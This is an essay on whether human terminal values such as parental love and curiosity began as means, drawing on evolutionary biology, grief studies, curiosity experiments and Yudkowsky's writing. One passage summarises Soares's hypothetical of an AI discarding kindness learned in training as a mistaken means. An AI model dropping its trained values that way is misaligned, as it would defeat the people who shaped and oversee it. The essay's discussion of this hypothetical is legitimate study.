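# Whether most human terminal values began as means to something else

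## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants because they believe it leads to something else they want. Friendship and beauty are common examples of terminal values, and money and medicine of instrumental ones. The distinction concerns what a person wants now, not how they came to want it. Some psychologists and writers on human motivation have argued that people want things for their own sake because those things once served some other end.

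A woman who spends her evenings reading about how glaciers move, with no exam ahead of her and nobody to impress, values understanding them for its own sake. Her love of learning may well exist because ancestors who investigated their surroundings left more descendants, and her interest in glaciers may go back to a geography course her school required. If so, her love of learning has an instrumental origin, meaning that it came to exist because it served some other end. It is still a terminal value, because she doesn't read in order to have children or pass the course, and she would carry on if someone convinced her that reading did nothing for either.

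It is less clear what a person should conclude when she learns that one of her desires began merely as a means. If most of what people care about began that way, rejecting desires because of that origin would mean rejecting nearly all of it.

### Means and ends in a single mind

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains the distinction with a trip to buy chocolate. A person who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket, so they pocket their car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. They no longer want to drive or carry the keys, but they still want chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza. Their desire to carry the keys always depended on another desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. This present dependence, called psychological instrumentality, makes a value instrumental.

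His other example has numbers in it. A sister has pneumonia, and her brother can give her penicillin or not. A utility function scores the outcomes: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies. A probability function gives the chance of each outcome for each action, and she lives with probability 0.9 if he gives the drug and 0.3 if he doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over the outcomes, of utility times probability:

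- giving penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- not giving it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So he gives his sister the penicillin. His utility function includes her life but not penicillin, whose value comes entirely from the probability that it will save her. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is a shortcut in planning. Aiming at an intermediate state saves effort when that state reliably leads to a good outcome. Someone who wants to get into their car won't tear off the door with a steam shovel, because a sensible planner drops an intermediate state when it doesn't lead to a good outcome.

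A terminal value, as the term is used here, can be conditional. The brother would withhold the drug if saving his sister destroyed the Earth, but he would still have wanted her to live for her own sake. The model also does not represent where values come from. Two deciders with the same utilities and beliefs choose alike, even if one got its utilities from natural selection and the other from a programmer. Anyone who thinks a value's origin should count for or against it has to add that as a separate claim.

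The distinction between means and ends is less clear in people than in the model. Yudkowsky points out that English uses the same word, "want", for the penicillin and for the sister's life, and he suspects that the brain doesn't separate the two kinds of value cleanly or store the whole history of how its values arose. Observers can also have trouble telling them apart. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health, and the choice looks the same either way. This makes it hard to use what one could call a filter by origin, meaning a procedure of reflection that discards desires because they began as means, since a person would first have to find out how their desires began.

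### Three ways a value can begin as a means

"Began as a means" can refer to at least three different histories.

In the evolutionary sense, a value began as a means if it served reproduction in a person's ancestors. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses the taste for sugar as an example. Ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and reproduced, and after a few thousand generations the whole population carried the gene. None of them needed to eat apples for the sake of having children. Yudkowsky compares this to a screwdriver, whose purpose existed in its designer's mind and never inside the tool. Taste buds have no designer. *Adaptation executors*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, describes evolution as only a historical and statistical fact about which ancestors reproduced. "Means" is therefore a figure of speech here, but it refers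 to something real, an evolutionary function, which is the effect on reproduction that explains why natural selection favoured the trait.

In the learning sense, a person came to want something because it led to reward. An innate reward signal in the brain strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and a thing that regularly brings reward can become attractive in itself. Money is the standard example of an end acquired this way. The person doesn't need to plan this or have any beliefs about what leads to what.

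A value began as a means in the planning sense if a person deliberately took something up as a step towards a goal and later kept it for its own sake. The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, describes a student who takes a subject because his college requires it, or because it pleases his parents, and ends up devoted to it, perhaps for life. His original motives have disappeared entirely. The course was literally a means, because the student had an end, believed the course served it, and could have said so if asked.

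One value can have all three histories. The woman who reads about glaciers may owe her general curiosity to natural selection, her confidence with maps to years of praise, and her choice of subject to a school timetable.

Allport's student was interested in his subject as a means, in his own mind, before the interest became an end. Friendship need never have been a means to genetic fitness in anybody's mind, so it need not have changed from means to end at any particular moment. The two cases are easy to confuse. Alignment Forum's *Subgoal stomp*, an entry on a site for AI safety research, names the change from instrumental to terminal value and treats it as a fault to avoid in machines. Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* applies the same name to human beings, saying that friendship, curiosity and other values were instrumental to genetic fitness and "have become" terminal. LessWrong's version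 of *Subgoal stomp* partly acknowledges the difference, since it describes evolution as an optimisation process and then adds that evolution is not an agent.

### How selection for reproduction produced many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks why people don't simply want to reproduce, if reproduction explains so much of what they want. He grants that a creature could in principle have reproduction as its only terminal value. It would not need hunger, because it would know that starving animals leave no offspring and would eat for that reason. It would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its reproductive prospects, and it would not bother with sex that involved contraception. People are not like this, and he explains why by the order in which two abilities appeared.

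For millions of years before any ancestor could plan far ahead, animals learned from reward signals, and selection favoured signals that tended to go with reproduction. Many steps could separate the reward from reproduction. An animal that eats sugar in autumn stores fat, which gets it through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. No early brain could have worked this out, but the animal didn't need to, because the apple tasted good and it only had to learn how to get more apples.

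Planning came later, and early humans used it to get what they already found rewarding, such as food, sex and allies. On Yudkowsky's account, this was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around the single goal of reproduction. A brain with that goal would also have needed knowledge that no one had. Biologists have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and inclusive genetic fitness, which counts a gene's effect on relatives as well as on direct offspring, is newer still. So selection, which he says favours only reproductive success, left people with many separate desires, which they still pursue when doing so no longer helps them reproduce. His examples include chocolate, recordings of Bach and learning for the love of it.

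The essay reports no experiments, and "reward first, planning later" compresses a great deal of evolutionary history into one line. But its main observation, that people enjoy sex with contraception and don't feel they have missed the point, doesn't depend on the details. A bigger gap is in Yudkowsky's step from a reward for discovering truths to a love of learning. A creature with such a reward might instead want the reward and treat learning as the way to get it. His account of selection doesn't establish which is true of humans, and people who think everyone ultimately wants pleasure will disagree with him.

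### The argument and its changing meaning

With these terms in place, the worry about the love of learning becomes an argument with two premises:

1. On reflection, a person should discard every desire that began as a means to something else.
2. Nearly everything that people want for its own sake began as a means to something else.
3. Therefore, on reflection, a person should discard nearly everything they want for its own sake.

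The conclusion follows only if "began as a means" has the same meaning in both premises.

If it has the evolutionary meaning, Premise 2 looks strong. Most basic human motives are plausible products of selection, although some could be side effects of traits that selection favoured for other reasons, which needs checking value by value. Premise 1 looks weaker. The person holding the car keys has a reason to put them down because they still want chocolate and have learned that the keys won't get it. Learning about natural selection gives the glacier reader no such reason to stop reading. She never read in order to have descendants, so no purpose of hers has lapsed, and giving up reading would not return her to a deeper aim. Yudkowsky grants that evolution also produced the tastes that make people find a life of pure reproduction dull, and he answers "So what?" That reply is barely an argument,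 but the comparison with the keys partly supplies one.

In the planning sense of the words, premise 1 is most persuasive in a case like this one. A man started saving to buy a house, bought it years ago, and still can't bring himself to spend anything. His friends might reasonably say that he has forgotten what the money was for. Even so, it would be odd to say the same to Allport's student, who is happy in his subject and has no wish to be rid of it. Premise 2 is hardly credible in this sense, because infants become attached to their parents well before they can make plans, and nobody starts loving their mother as a step in a plan.

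The learning meaning falls somewhere in between. Allport thought that all adult purposes go back to infancy, which would support premise 2, but he also held that the remaining tie is historical and no longer functional, which counts against premise 1. Learning can't be the origin of everything people want, because something must already be rewarding before anyone can learn from reward. This limits how far learning could support premise 2.

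A reader could therefore accept premise 1 while thinking of the man with the savings, accept premise 2 while thinking of natural selection, and reach a conclusion that neither example supports. A defender of the argument could stipulate that a desire "began as a means" if it did so in any of the three senses. That keeps the meaning fixed and makes premise 2 easy to accept, but it makes premise 1 much harder to accept, because it now has to cover the evolutionary cases, where it was weakest.

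A more promising defence would drop the car keys example and offer a debunking argument, an argument that the causes of a belief or attitude give a reason to stop trusting it. If natural selection would have made people value their children whether or not children matter, perhaps they should be less confident that children matter, even though they never held reproduction as a goal. This argument needs a separate answer. How much of premise 2 is true, and in which sense, depends on the particular values, since parental love and a taste for money are unlikely to have the same kind of history.

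### Extrapolated volition and the filter by origin

Premise 1 also leaves open what reflection involves. One well-known proposal is extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want under those conditions, if people had also "grown up farther together", and would act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. The history of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred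 never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing.

In the second case, history matters only as evidence of which desire is driving Fred. His own wish to be free of hatred is the reason for setting that desire aside. If the same inspection showed that his love of music began as a way of pleasing his father, that love would still count unless Fred minded. The procedure depends on whether Fred wants a given desire to count, so it doesn't exclude desires because of their origin unless the person sincerely wants it to. Yudkowsky also says outright that a physical explanation of why someone values a thing does not devalue it.

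A strict filter by origin seems to have no prominent defender as a rule for human values. The closest idea is a warning about AI in Nate Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). It suggests that an AI that became kind because kindness served its training might, on reflection, decide it had mistaken a means for an end and replace its kindness with other tools that do the same job. Soares calls his specific examples implausible and uses them to show how much can depend on how a mind resolves its inner conflicts. He doesn't recommend that anyone replace their values this way. The filter is therefore mainly useful as a test case for other proposals, such as the philosopher Richard Brandt's test of whether a desire would survive full information, or reflective endorsement, which is a person's considered approval of their own desire. An adequate test should be able to explain why the glacier reader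 may keep her evenings, if she may, and why the man with the savings perhaps ought to reconsider.

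## Parental love: its evolutionary function and what parents want

A father who sits up all night with a feverish baby is doing something natural selection favours, but almost certainly not for that reason. Parental love is the clearest case of a desire with an evolutionary function that nobody intends. Biologists can explain fairly exactly why selection would favour it, so it strongly supports the claim that terminal values began as means, if "began as means" is understood in the evolutionary sense. What the father himself wants is a separate question, and the evidence on it is more mixed.

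### Why selection favours helping a child

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself when rB > C. The cost C is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose, and the benefit B is the number of extra offspring the relative can expect to have. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the relative shares a given gene with the helper through common descent. It is 1/2 for a child and 1/8 for a first cousin.

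Suppose a mother shares her food with her daughter through a bad winter. Going hungry reduces the number of children the mother will later have by 0.6 on average, and the food adds 2 to the number her daughter will eventually have. Then rB is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is more than 0.6, so selection favours sharing. If the food went to a cousin instead, with the same benefit, rB would be 1/8 × 2 = 0.25, and selection would favour keeping it. Sharing with her daughter is favoured because it leaves more copies of a rare gene the mother carries. Each of her own children has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, so having 0.6 fewer children means 0.3 fewer copies on average. Each grandchild has a 1/4 chance, so two more grandchildren add 0.5.

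None of these quantities is a desire. The rule applies to wasps as well as people, and a mother who has never heard of genes can act in line with it by loving her daughter.

Biologists have long distinguished what triggers a behaviour from why it evolved. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began flying south on the night of 25 August. Shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass set it off. But warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, so selection had favoured birds that responded to such cues. Mayr called day length and weather proximate causes, and the history of selection an ultimate cause. *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (Tinbergen, 1963) separates four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it affects survival and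 reproduction, and how it evolved. A parent's wish for her child to be well is part of the mechanism that produces parental care. Hamilton's rule helps explain why parents have that mechanism, but it doesn't imply that they have a second, hidden wish.

Philosophers also use "ultimate", but they mean nearly the opposite. For them, an ultimate desire is a terminal value. Someone who hears that reproduction is the "ultimate" reason for parental love could easily mistake this claim about ancestors for one about what parents want.

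### Imagined grief and the age of the child

In Hamilton's rule, relatedness is 1/2 for children of every age, but the possible benefit depends on how many offspring a child can still expect to have, which biologists call reproductive value. If half of all newborns reach adulthood and adults have four children on average, a newborn's reproductive value is roughly 2. A twelve-year-old with a 90 per cent chance of reaching adulthood has a value of 3.6. A 35-year-old daughter who has had most of her children might have a value of 1. So if selection shaped how much parents mind losing a child, their grief should rise with the child's age through childhood and fall afterwards.

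Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989), in *Human Grief*, tested this with adults in Canada. They asked people to imagine the deaths of two sons or two daughters of different ages, from one day to fifty years, and to judge which death would cause the parents more grief. They turned these choices into a scale using a standard method, which places two deaths further apart when a larger majority picks one over the other. They then compared the resulting grief curve with the reproductive values of people in British Columbia and of women among the !Kung, a southern African people who lived by hunting and gathering.

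The grief ratings correlated more strongly with reproductive value than with age. *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* (Read the Sequences), an essay by Yudkowsky that draws on Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal*, gives the correlations as 0.64 for Canadian reproductive values and 0.92 for !Kung values. Imagined grief rose until just before adolescence and then began to drop.

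For Yudkowsky, the gap between those two numbers matters most. If parents were tracking their children's reproductive prospects, even unconsciously, they should use the prospects children have in Canada. Infant mortality is a likely reason the curves differ. Where nearly every baby survives, a newborn can expect to have about as many children as a ten-year-old can, but under harsher conditions the ten-year-old can expect clearly more. The Canadians' answers fitted the harsher conditions, which almost none of them had experienced. We would expect this if people inherit a disposition that selection shaped long ago and that doesn't adjust to current birth and death rates.

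Parents might still be calculating, using an unconscious estimate of reproductive value that is thousands of years out of date. The correlations can't exclude this. But such an estimate would have to leave out everything parents know about modern medicine, and it seems to do nothing except set the strength of their feelings, so it is hard to distinguish from an inherited disposition to feel that way. A bigger problem for Yudkowsky is his further conclusion that parents care about children for the children's own sake. Evidence against secret calculation of reproductive value doesn't establish that, because parents might still want something else, such as company, status or their own peace of mind.

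The study is also weaker evidence than its correlation of 0.92 suggests. Yudkowsky gives the sample as 221 people, but each correlation compares average ratings at only ten ages. Two smooth curves that both rise in childhood and fall in adulthood will correlate highly whatever produced them. Age was an easy predictor to outperform, since a straight line cannot follow a curve that rises and then falls. The researchers used only one hunter-gatherer population, the twentieth-century !Kung, whose patterns of birth and death may have differed from those of ancestral humans.

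The participants were also guessing at other people's grief. Yudkowsky says that, as far as he knows, studies of actual parental grief agree with the result, and he adds that imagined grief is what makes parents protect a living child. This second point applies well to a mother imagining the loss of her own son, but less well to a stranger ranking the grief of hypothetical parents. The stranger may be drawing on shared ideas about which deaths are most tragic.

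Studies of grief provide limited evidence. *When a child dies* (Littlefield and Rushton, 1986) found, in ratings by 263 bereaved parents, more grief among mothers than fathers, and more for healthy children than for unhealthy ones. *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives* (Segal and Bouchard, 1993) found that surviving identical twins reported more intense grief than surviving fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, so Hamilton's rule predicts a difference in this direction, but they may also be closer companions.

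Social explanations can predict some of the same patterns. *Do Social Timing and Gender Matter to Parental Depression*, a study of bereaved parents in China, found that parents' mental health suffered more when the child died in young adulthood than in middle or late adulthood. It attributes this to the young adult not yet having taken up adult roles. Reproductive value also falls over those years, so the finding can't distinguish the social explanation from the evolutionary one. Grief itself may not be an adaptation. In the lecture *Why Do We Grieve?*, May (2026) suggested that adult grief may be an unavoidable consequence of emotions that are useful in childhood.

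Together, this evidence makes an inherited disposition plausible, but the study isn't decisive. Even if love does vary with a child's health or age, that wouldn't show that the parent loves the child as a means to grandchildren. A feature can affect how strongly someone cares about a person without being what they care about. For example, people often feel more tenderness towards a child with a round face and large eyes, but this doesn't show that they want the child to be safe for the sake of those features.

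### Would selection produce parents who want only their own pleasure?

Someone who accepts all of this might still think that parents look after children for their own benefit. On this view, a father comforts his crying baby because the crying distresses him and he wants the distress to stop. His concern for the baby would then be a means to his own comfort.

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue against this on evolutionary grounds. They compare a parent who ultimately wants only pleasure and the avoidance of pain with one who also ultimately wants the child to do well. Selection favors parents who help their children, but the first parent helps only if he notices that the child is in trouble, feels bad about it, and believes that helping is the best way to feel better. The second can help as soon as he notices the trouble.

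Suppose, using invented figures, that a parent who notices his child needs help acts on the direct desire 95 per cent of the time. The longer route has two steps, each of which works 95 per cent of the time, so it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If the two routes fail independently, a parent with both fails with probability 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.005, so the child gets help more than 99 per cent of the time. Sober and Wilson also think the direct desire would have been readily available for selection to act on and would require little extra, because the pleasure-seeking parent already needs a mind that can form beliefs and desires about the child. They conclude that parents probably evolved both kinds of ultimate desire.

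The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007) that they had assumed too much about how a pleasure-seeking mind would have to work. They treated the belief that helping will bring relief as an ordinary belief, which evidence can overturn. But minds may also contain built-in, belief-like states that are cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning. If selection installed a fixed state of this kind, representing that helping one's child brings relief, no experience would dislodge it. In the invented example, the second step would then work every time, so the longer route would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the direct desire on its own would have no advantage.

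Stich's reply seems to defeat the claim that selection *must* have preferred the direct desire to a desire for pleasure. The case for having both desires is a little stronger, since a backup helps when the main route fails. But that depends on the two routes failing independently, and exhaustion or drunkenness would probably disable both. How much a backup is worth also depends on what selection could easily have built from the brains that already existed, which neither side can measure.

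We can test the two pictures without guessing about selection by imagining a man whose daughter is lost in a snowstorm. Someone offers him a pill that will leave him calm and convinced that she is safe at home. If all he wants is to stop feeling dreadful, and he believes the pill works, he has an excellent reason to take it. Most parents would presumably refuse it and keep searching. Stich's pleasure-seeker could refuse as well, because a fixed state in his mind represents helping as the only way to get relief. But then he has to know that the pill would work, perhaps well enough to bet on it, while another part of his mind keeps treating it as useless.

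This is possible, but it makes his concern for his daughter look very much like a terminal value, since nothing he could learn about his own feelings would make him give up the search. A defender of the pleasure view can say that the concern still depends on his distress, and that the father would stop searching if he no longer minded distress at all, though nobody knows how to test this. The defender can also say that the father refuses the pill because the thought of taking it is too painful. That might be right in a particular case, but the same explanation could be given for refusing almost anything.

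Nesse (2005) raises a related possibility, a drug that would safely prevent grief. He thinks a world with such a drug would seem inhuman to many people, even though the drug would remove a vast amount of suffering. He reports no experiment on these attitudes, but his observation suggests that people don't think a death is bad only because it causes them pain.

Stich's argument allows that parental love may be a means to pleasure, but it doesn't support the idea that parents love their children as a means to reproduction. Whether parents ultimately want pleasure or their children's welfare, reproduction explains why they have that desire but isn't itself what they desire.

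### Reproduction as an organism's "terminal goal"

Some scientists use "terminal" and "instrumental" the other way round. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, write that the terminal goal of a biological agent is self-persistence, by which they mean surviving long enough to replicate. Its instrumental goals are the things it does to achieve this, as when a bacterium moves towards food or regulates its temperature, acidity and water balance. In this usage, a mother's love would presumably be instrumental too, even when she sincerely loves her child for its own sake.

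*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a fuller account of how such goals could fit together. Heylighen calls fitness, meaning survival, growth and reproduction, the fundamental value of living things, and he takes the mechanism from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Natural selection could in principle act on every mistake directly, as when an animal eats poisonous berries and dies. But an animal that spits out anything bitter corrects the mistake before it is fatal. Campbell called the sense of taste a vicarious selector because it rejects the bad action in place of natural selection. Later selectors prevent harm further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and imagination lets it avoid the thorn bush altogether. Heylighen includes the brain systems behind attachment among these selectors, so parental love fits easily into his account.

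It is doubtful that any of this describes something the organism wants. An animal that dislikes bitterness will spit out a bitter berry that would have nourished it and swallow a sweet one that kills it. Heylighen acknowledges mistakes of the second sort, and says that selection weeds out organisms that make them systematically. But selection corrects the population, over generations. The animal swallowed the sweet berry because it liked sweetness, not as a means of staying healthy. A person who pursues a means also wants the end, and so can notice when the means has stopped working and correct the mistake themselves.

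Heylighen could reply that he defines a value as only a systematic preference, and that an organism built by selection does systematically prefer what promotes fitness. This reasonably describes how organisms are built, and it helps explain why taste, pain and attachment fit the body's needs so well. But it is least accurate when the selectors conflict with fitness, as with the sweet poison, because the organism then follows the selectors. In his own account of human choice, people pick goals that score well on their internal value system. He also denies that this system combines its many judgements into a single score, so a person has no overall quantity called fitness to maximise.

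Hamidi and Deacon go further. They put quotation marks around the "goal" of replication when they diagram it, and they say it isn't an optimised objective, because organisms only have to do well enough to persist. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and there is no common scale on which one is the better solution. They therefore deny that this terminal goal could rank all the outcomes an agent might face.

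A mother who adopted Hamidi and Deacon's vocabulary and discarded every desire that began as a means would give up her love for her daughter and keep only replication, which may never have interested her and couldn't help her choose between most of the things she might do. Suppose she learned that her daughter, an only child, could never have children. In the biologists' sense, she would have lost a route to replication. If she had wanted her daughter to be well only for the sake of grandchildren, the news would remove her reason, as the earthquake removed the reason for carrying the car keys. But she would still want her daughter to get home safely, though she might be very sad about the grandchildren.

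## Curiosity and boredom

A mother can love her daughter without ever thinking about reproduction, so it is fairly easy to separate what she wants from the evolutionary function of her love. This is harder with curiosity, because knowledge that helped human ancestors reproduce, such as where to find water, also helps with things people want today, such as staying alive. Someone who explores may want the knowledge for its own sake or for what it will get them, and they might behave the same way in either case. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these motives by making the knowledge useless and checking whether people and animals still want it.

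### Wanting information that has no use

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles for no food reward. He argued that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things. The monkeys' behavior was hard to explain under Clark Hull's influential theory, which traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. But Hull could say that the monkeys had learned to like handling objects because handling had often led to food.

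Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why most psychologists rejected the idea that exploring becomes rewarding because it leads to rewards such as food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that connection. A learned reward also loses its power to motivate when the original reward stops following it, but the chance to explore does not. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one.

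A puzzle might still teach a monkey something useful, so *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) studied whether macaques would seek information they couldn't use. The macaques were due a drink of water that could be large or small, and they could choose to find out its size a little early. They chose to find out, even though knowing couldn't change the drink. In a related experiment, macaques picked between three coloured targets. The first always led to a symbol that showed the size of the drink, the second did so half the time, and the third led only to meaningless symbols. The monkeys strongly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third.

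Perhaps the monkeys wanted the pleasure of looking forward to a large drink. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* builds a model on this idea, and the model reproduces the monkeys' choices between the three targets. If this explanation is right, the information was a means to a pleasant feeling.

The same doubt applies to some human studies. *When knowledge hurts* describes an experiment in which people could learn the result of a coin-flip lottery immediately if they accepted some pain. The result was already fixed. People wanted the information less when the pain was stronger, but they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They also wanted it more when the expected prize was larger and when the two possible prizes were further apart, though neither made the information more useful. People who enjoy anticipating a prize, or who can't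 stand suspense, would plausibly behave like this.

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues had 19 students read 40 trivia questions in a brain scanner, guess each answer, and rate their confidence and curiosity. The caudate, a region that earlier work had linked to anticipating reward, was more active when students were more curious. In a later experiment, 10 students could spend scarce tokens to see answers, and another 20 could wait to see them. Both groups were more likely to do so when they were more curious.

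Even the answer to a trivia question might be useful one day. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, a study from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, concludes that people generally pursue useful information even where their curiosity looks idle. This is weaker evidence against curiosity as a terminal value than it may seem, because if natural selection made people curious about the kinds of things that tended to matter, they would often seek useful information while wanting it for its own sake.

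The students were most curious when they thought they had about an even chance of being right. Those with no idea of the answer were less curious, even though they would have learned more from seeing it.

Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) argue that theories in which people gather information now to earn more later can't explain why people want information for its own sake. That seems right about the coin flips, where there was nothing more to earn. It is still unclear whether the people in that experiment ultimately wanted to know or wanted to feel better.

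### A simulated bird that needs novelty

If knowledge matters to reproduction mainly through its uses, why wouldn't selection reward only the uses? Singh and colleagues tested this with simulated animals that learn by reinforcement, which means that they adjust their behaviour to get more of a number called reward. The researchers kept reward separate from fitness, the number by which they scored a whole lifetime. They then searched for the reward function that produced the fittest learner:

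r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a lifetime in which the animal learns only from r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over the environments the animal might be born into.

In one simulation, fitness was the number of meals an animal ate. Its world was a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes, whose locations differed from one lifetime to the next. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step right after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one made hunger less unpleasant when a box was open, whether or not a meal followed. With this reward, the animal spent the foodless half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it already knew where to go when food appeared.

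The other simulation gives a larger contrast. A bird lives among three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there, and once it has eaten, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird is rewarded for eating and for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after one step earns 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. The researchers varied the weights on the two rewards and counted the worms eaten in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

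| What the bird gets rewarded for | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random. It can't remember which corridors it has just checked, so it expects worms where it has found them before and gets stuck. The novelty reward keeps a bird moving to places it hasn't visited lately. The bird still needs some reward for eating, or it would walk past the worms.

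Novelty is a means here only from the point of view of the researchers, who keep whichever reward function leads to the most worms. The bird seeks novelty, but not because it believes novelty leads to worms. The clearest example is the animal with the boxes, which opened them for half its life without getting a meal.

The simulations don't show that selection did this in human ancestors. The researchers designed the novelty measure and put the bird in a world where food keeps moving. They also point out that such rewards mostly make up for an animal's limitations. A bird that could remember where it had looked might not need a novelty reward, and could even find fewer worms with one. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by trying only to maximise its descendants. An agent without that understanding does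 better if it also values steps along the way, such as eating. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason why people don't care only about reproducing, and the bird is a small working example of it.

### When a good explorer stops exploring

Yudkowsky grants in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that evolution may have given humans boredom so that they would explore, then adds, "But now we explore for its own sake."

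Suppose one option always pays 0.6 a round. A second, untried option also pays a fixed amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With N rounds left, staying with the known option earns 0.6N. Trying the new one earns 0.5 on average in the first round and reveals what it pays, so one can choose the better option from then on. The new option has a 0.6 chance of being worse, in which case each later round earns 0.6, and a 0.4 chance of being better, in which case each earns 0.8 on average. The expected value of each later round is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the expected total is 0.5 + 0.68(N − 1).

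- With 2 rounds left, trying the new option earns 1.18 on average, and staying earns 1.20.
- With 3 rounds left, trying earns 1.86 and staying earns 1.80.
- With 10 rounds left, trying earns 6.62 and staying earns 6.00.

Trying the new option loses 0.1 in the first round and gains 0.08 in each later round, so it is worthwhile only when three or more rounds are left.

Suppose someone tries the new option and it pays 0.3. An ideal explorer, who cares only about the payments, will never choose it again. A person who gets bored might go back to it every fifth round for a change, which lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.54. This is a mistake if they care only about the payments, but not if each change is worth more than 0.3 to them. Yudkowsky thinks people value a steady supply of novelty even when it is not the most efficient way to explore.

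He contrasts them with an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. It would search for better ways to make paperclips for as long as the search was worth the resources it used, and then use the best method indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) restate the argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible cheesecake, and then eat the best one over and over until the end of time. The AI would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would be making an error.

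Some critics reply that useful exploration would look like boredom anyway, because the world keeps changing. If the second option's payment changes to a new random amount every ten rounds, the ideal explorer should try it again after each change, since each block of ten is a new problem with N = 10. An observer might think the explorer got bored every ten rounds. If the payment changed every two rounds, trying it wouldn't be worthwhile. Critics also point out that the animals that seem to suffer from monotony, such as parrots and dogs, tend to be those that must learn a lot in changing conditions, while spiders and sea urchins apparently cope with it well.

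The critics seem right that a bored person and an ideal explorer would often behave similarly, since in ordinary life few people know all their options or can be sure that nothing will change. But this doesn't show that they have the same motive. If both learned that the payments had stopped changing, the ideal explorer would settle on the better option for good, while the bored person would still want a change. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates the behaviour that helps a mind learn, the evolved drive that produces it in humans, and curiosity as something people care about for its own sake. An argument that a mind will need the behaviour doesn't establish that it will have the drive or care about curiosity for its own sake.

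The calculation shows only that good exploration doesn't require boredom. Whether people value novelty for its own sake is an empirical question, and some readers of *In Praise of Boredom* doubted Yudkowsky's description of people. One argued that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that they want a new car for the status rather than to learn from it. Another mentioned people who play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and enjoy it. Yudkowsky does allow for some repetition, since he thinks people shouldn't get bored with breathing or reasoning, but the *Mario Kart* players are harder to reconcile with his view. Their example suggests that his taste for new insights isn't universal, though it doesn't count much against the weaker claim that most people want some variety for its own sake.

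### Is curiosity inborn or learned?

The AI alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Jessica Taylor disagreed in an online discussion about whether boredom is instrumental. Taylor objected to Yudkowsky's use of boredom as an example of a human value because she thought it was instrumental to other values. Byrnes asked what she meant, since in evolutionary terms everything from friendship to the dislike of pain is instrumental. Within a lifetime, he thought boredom was unpleasant in itself, as part of the brain's inborn reward system.

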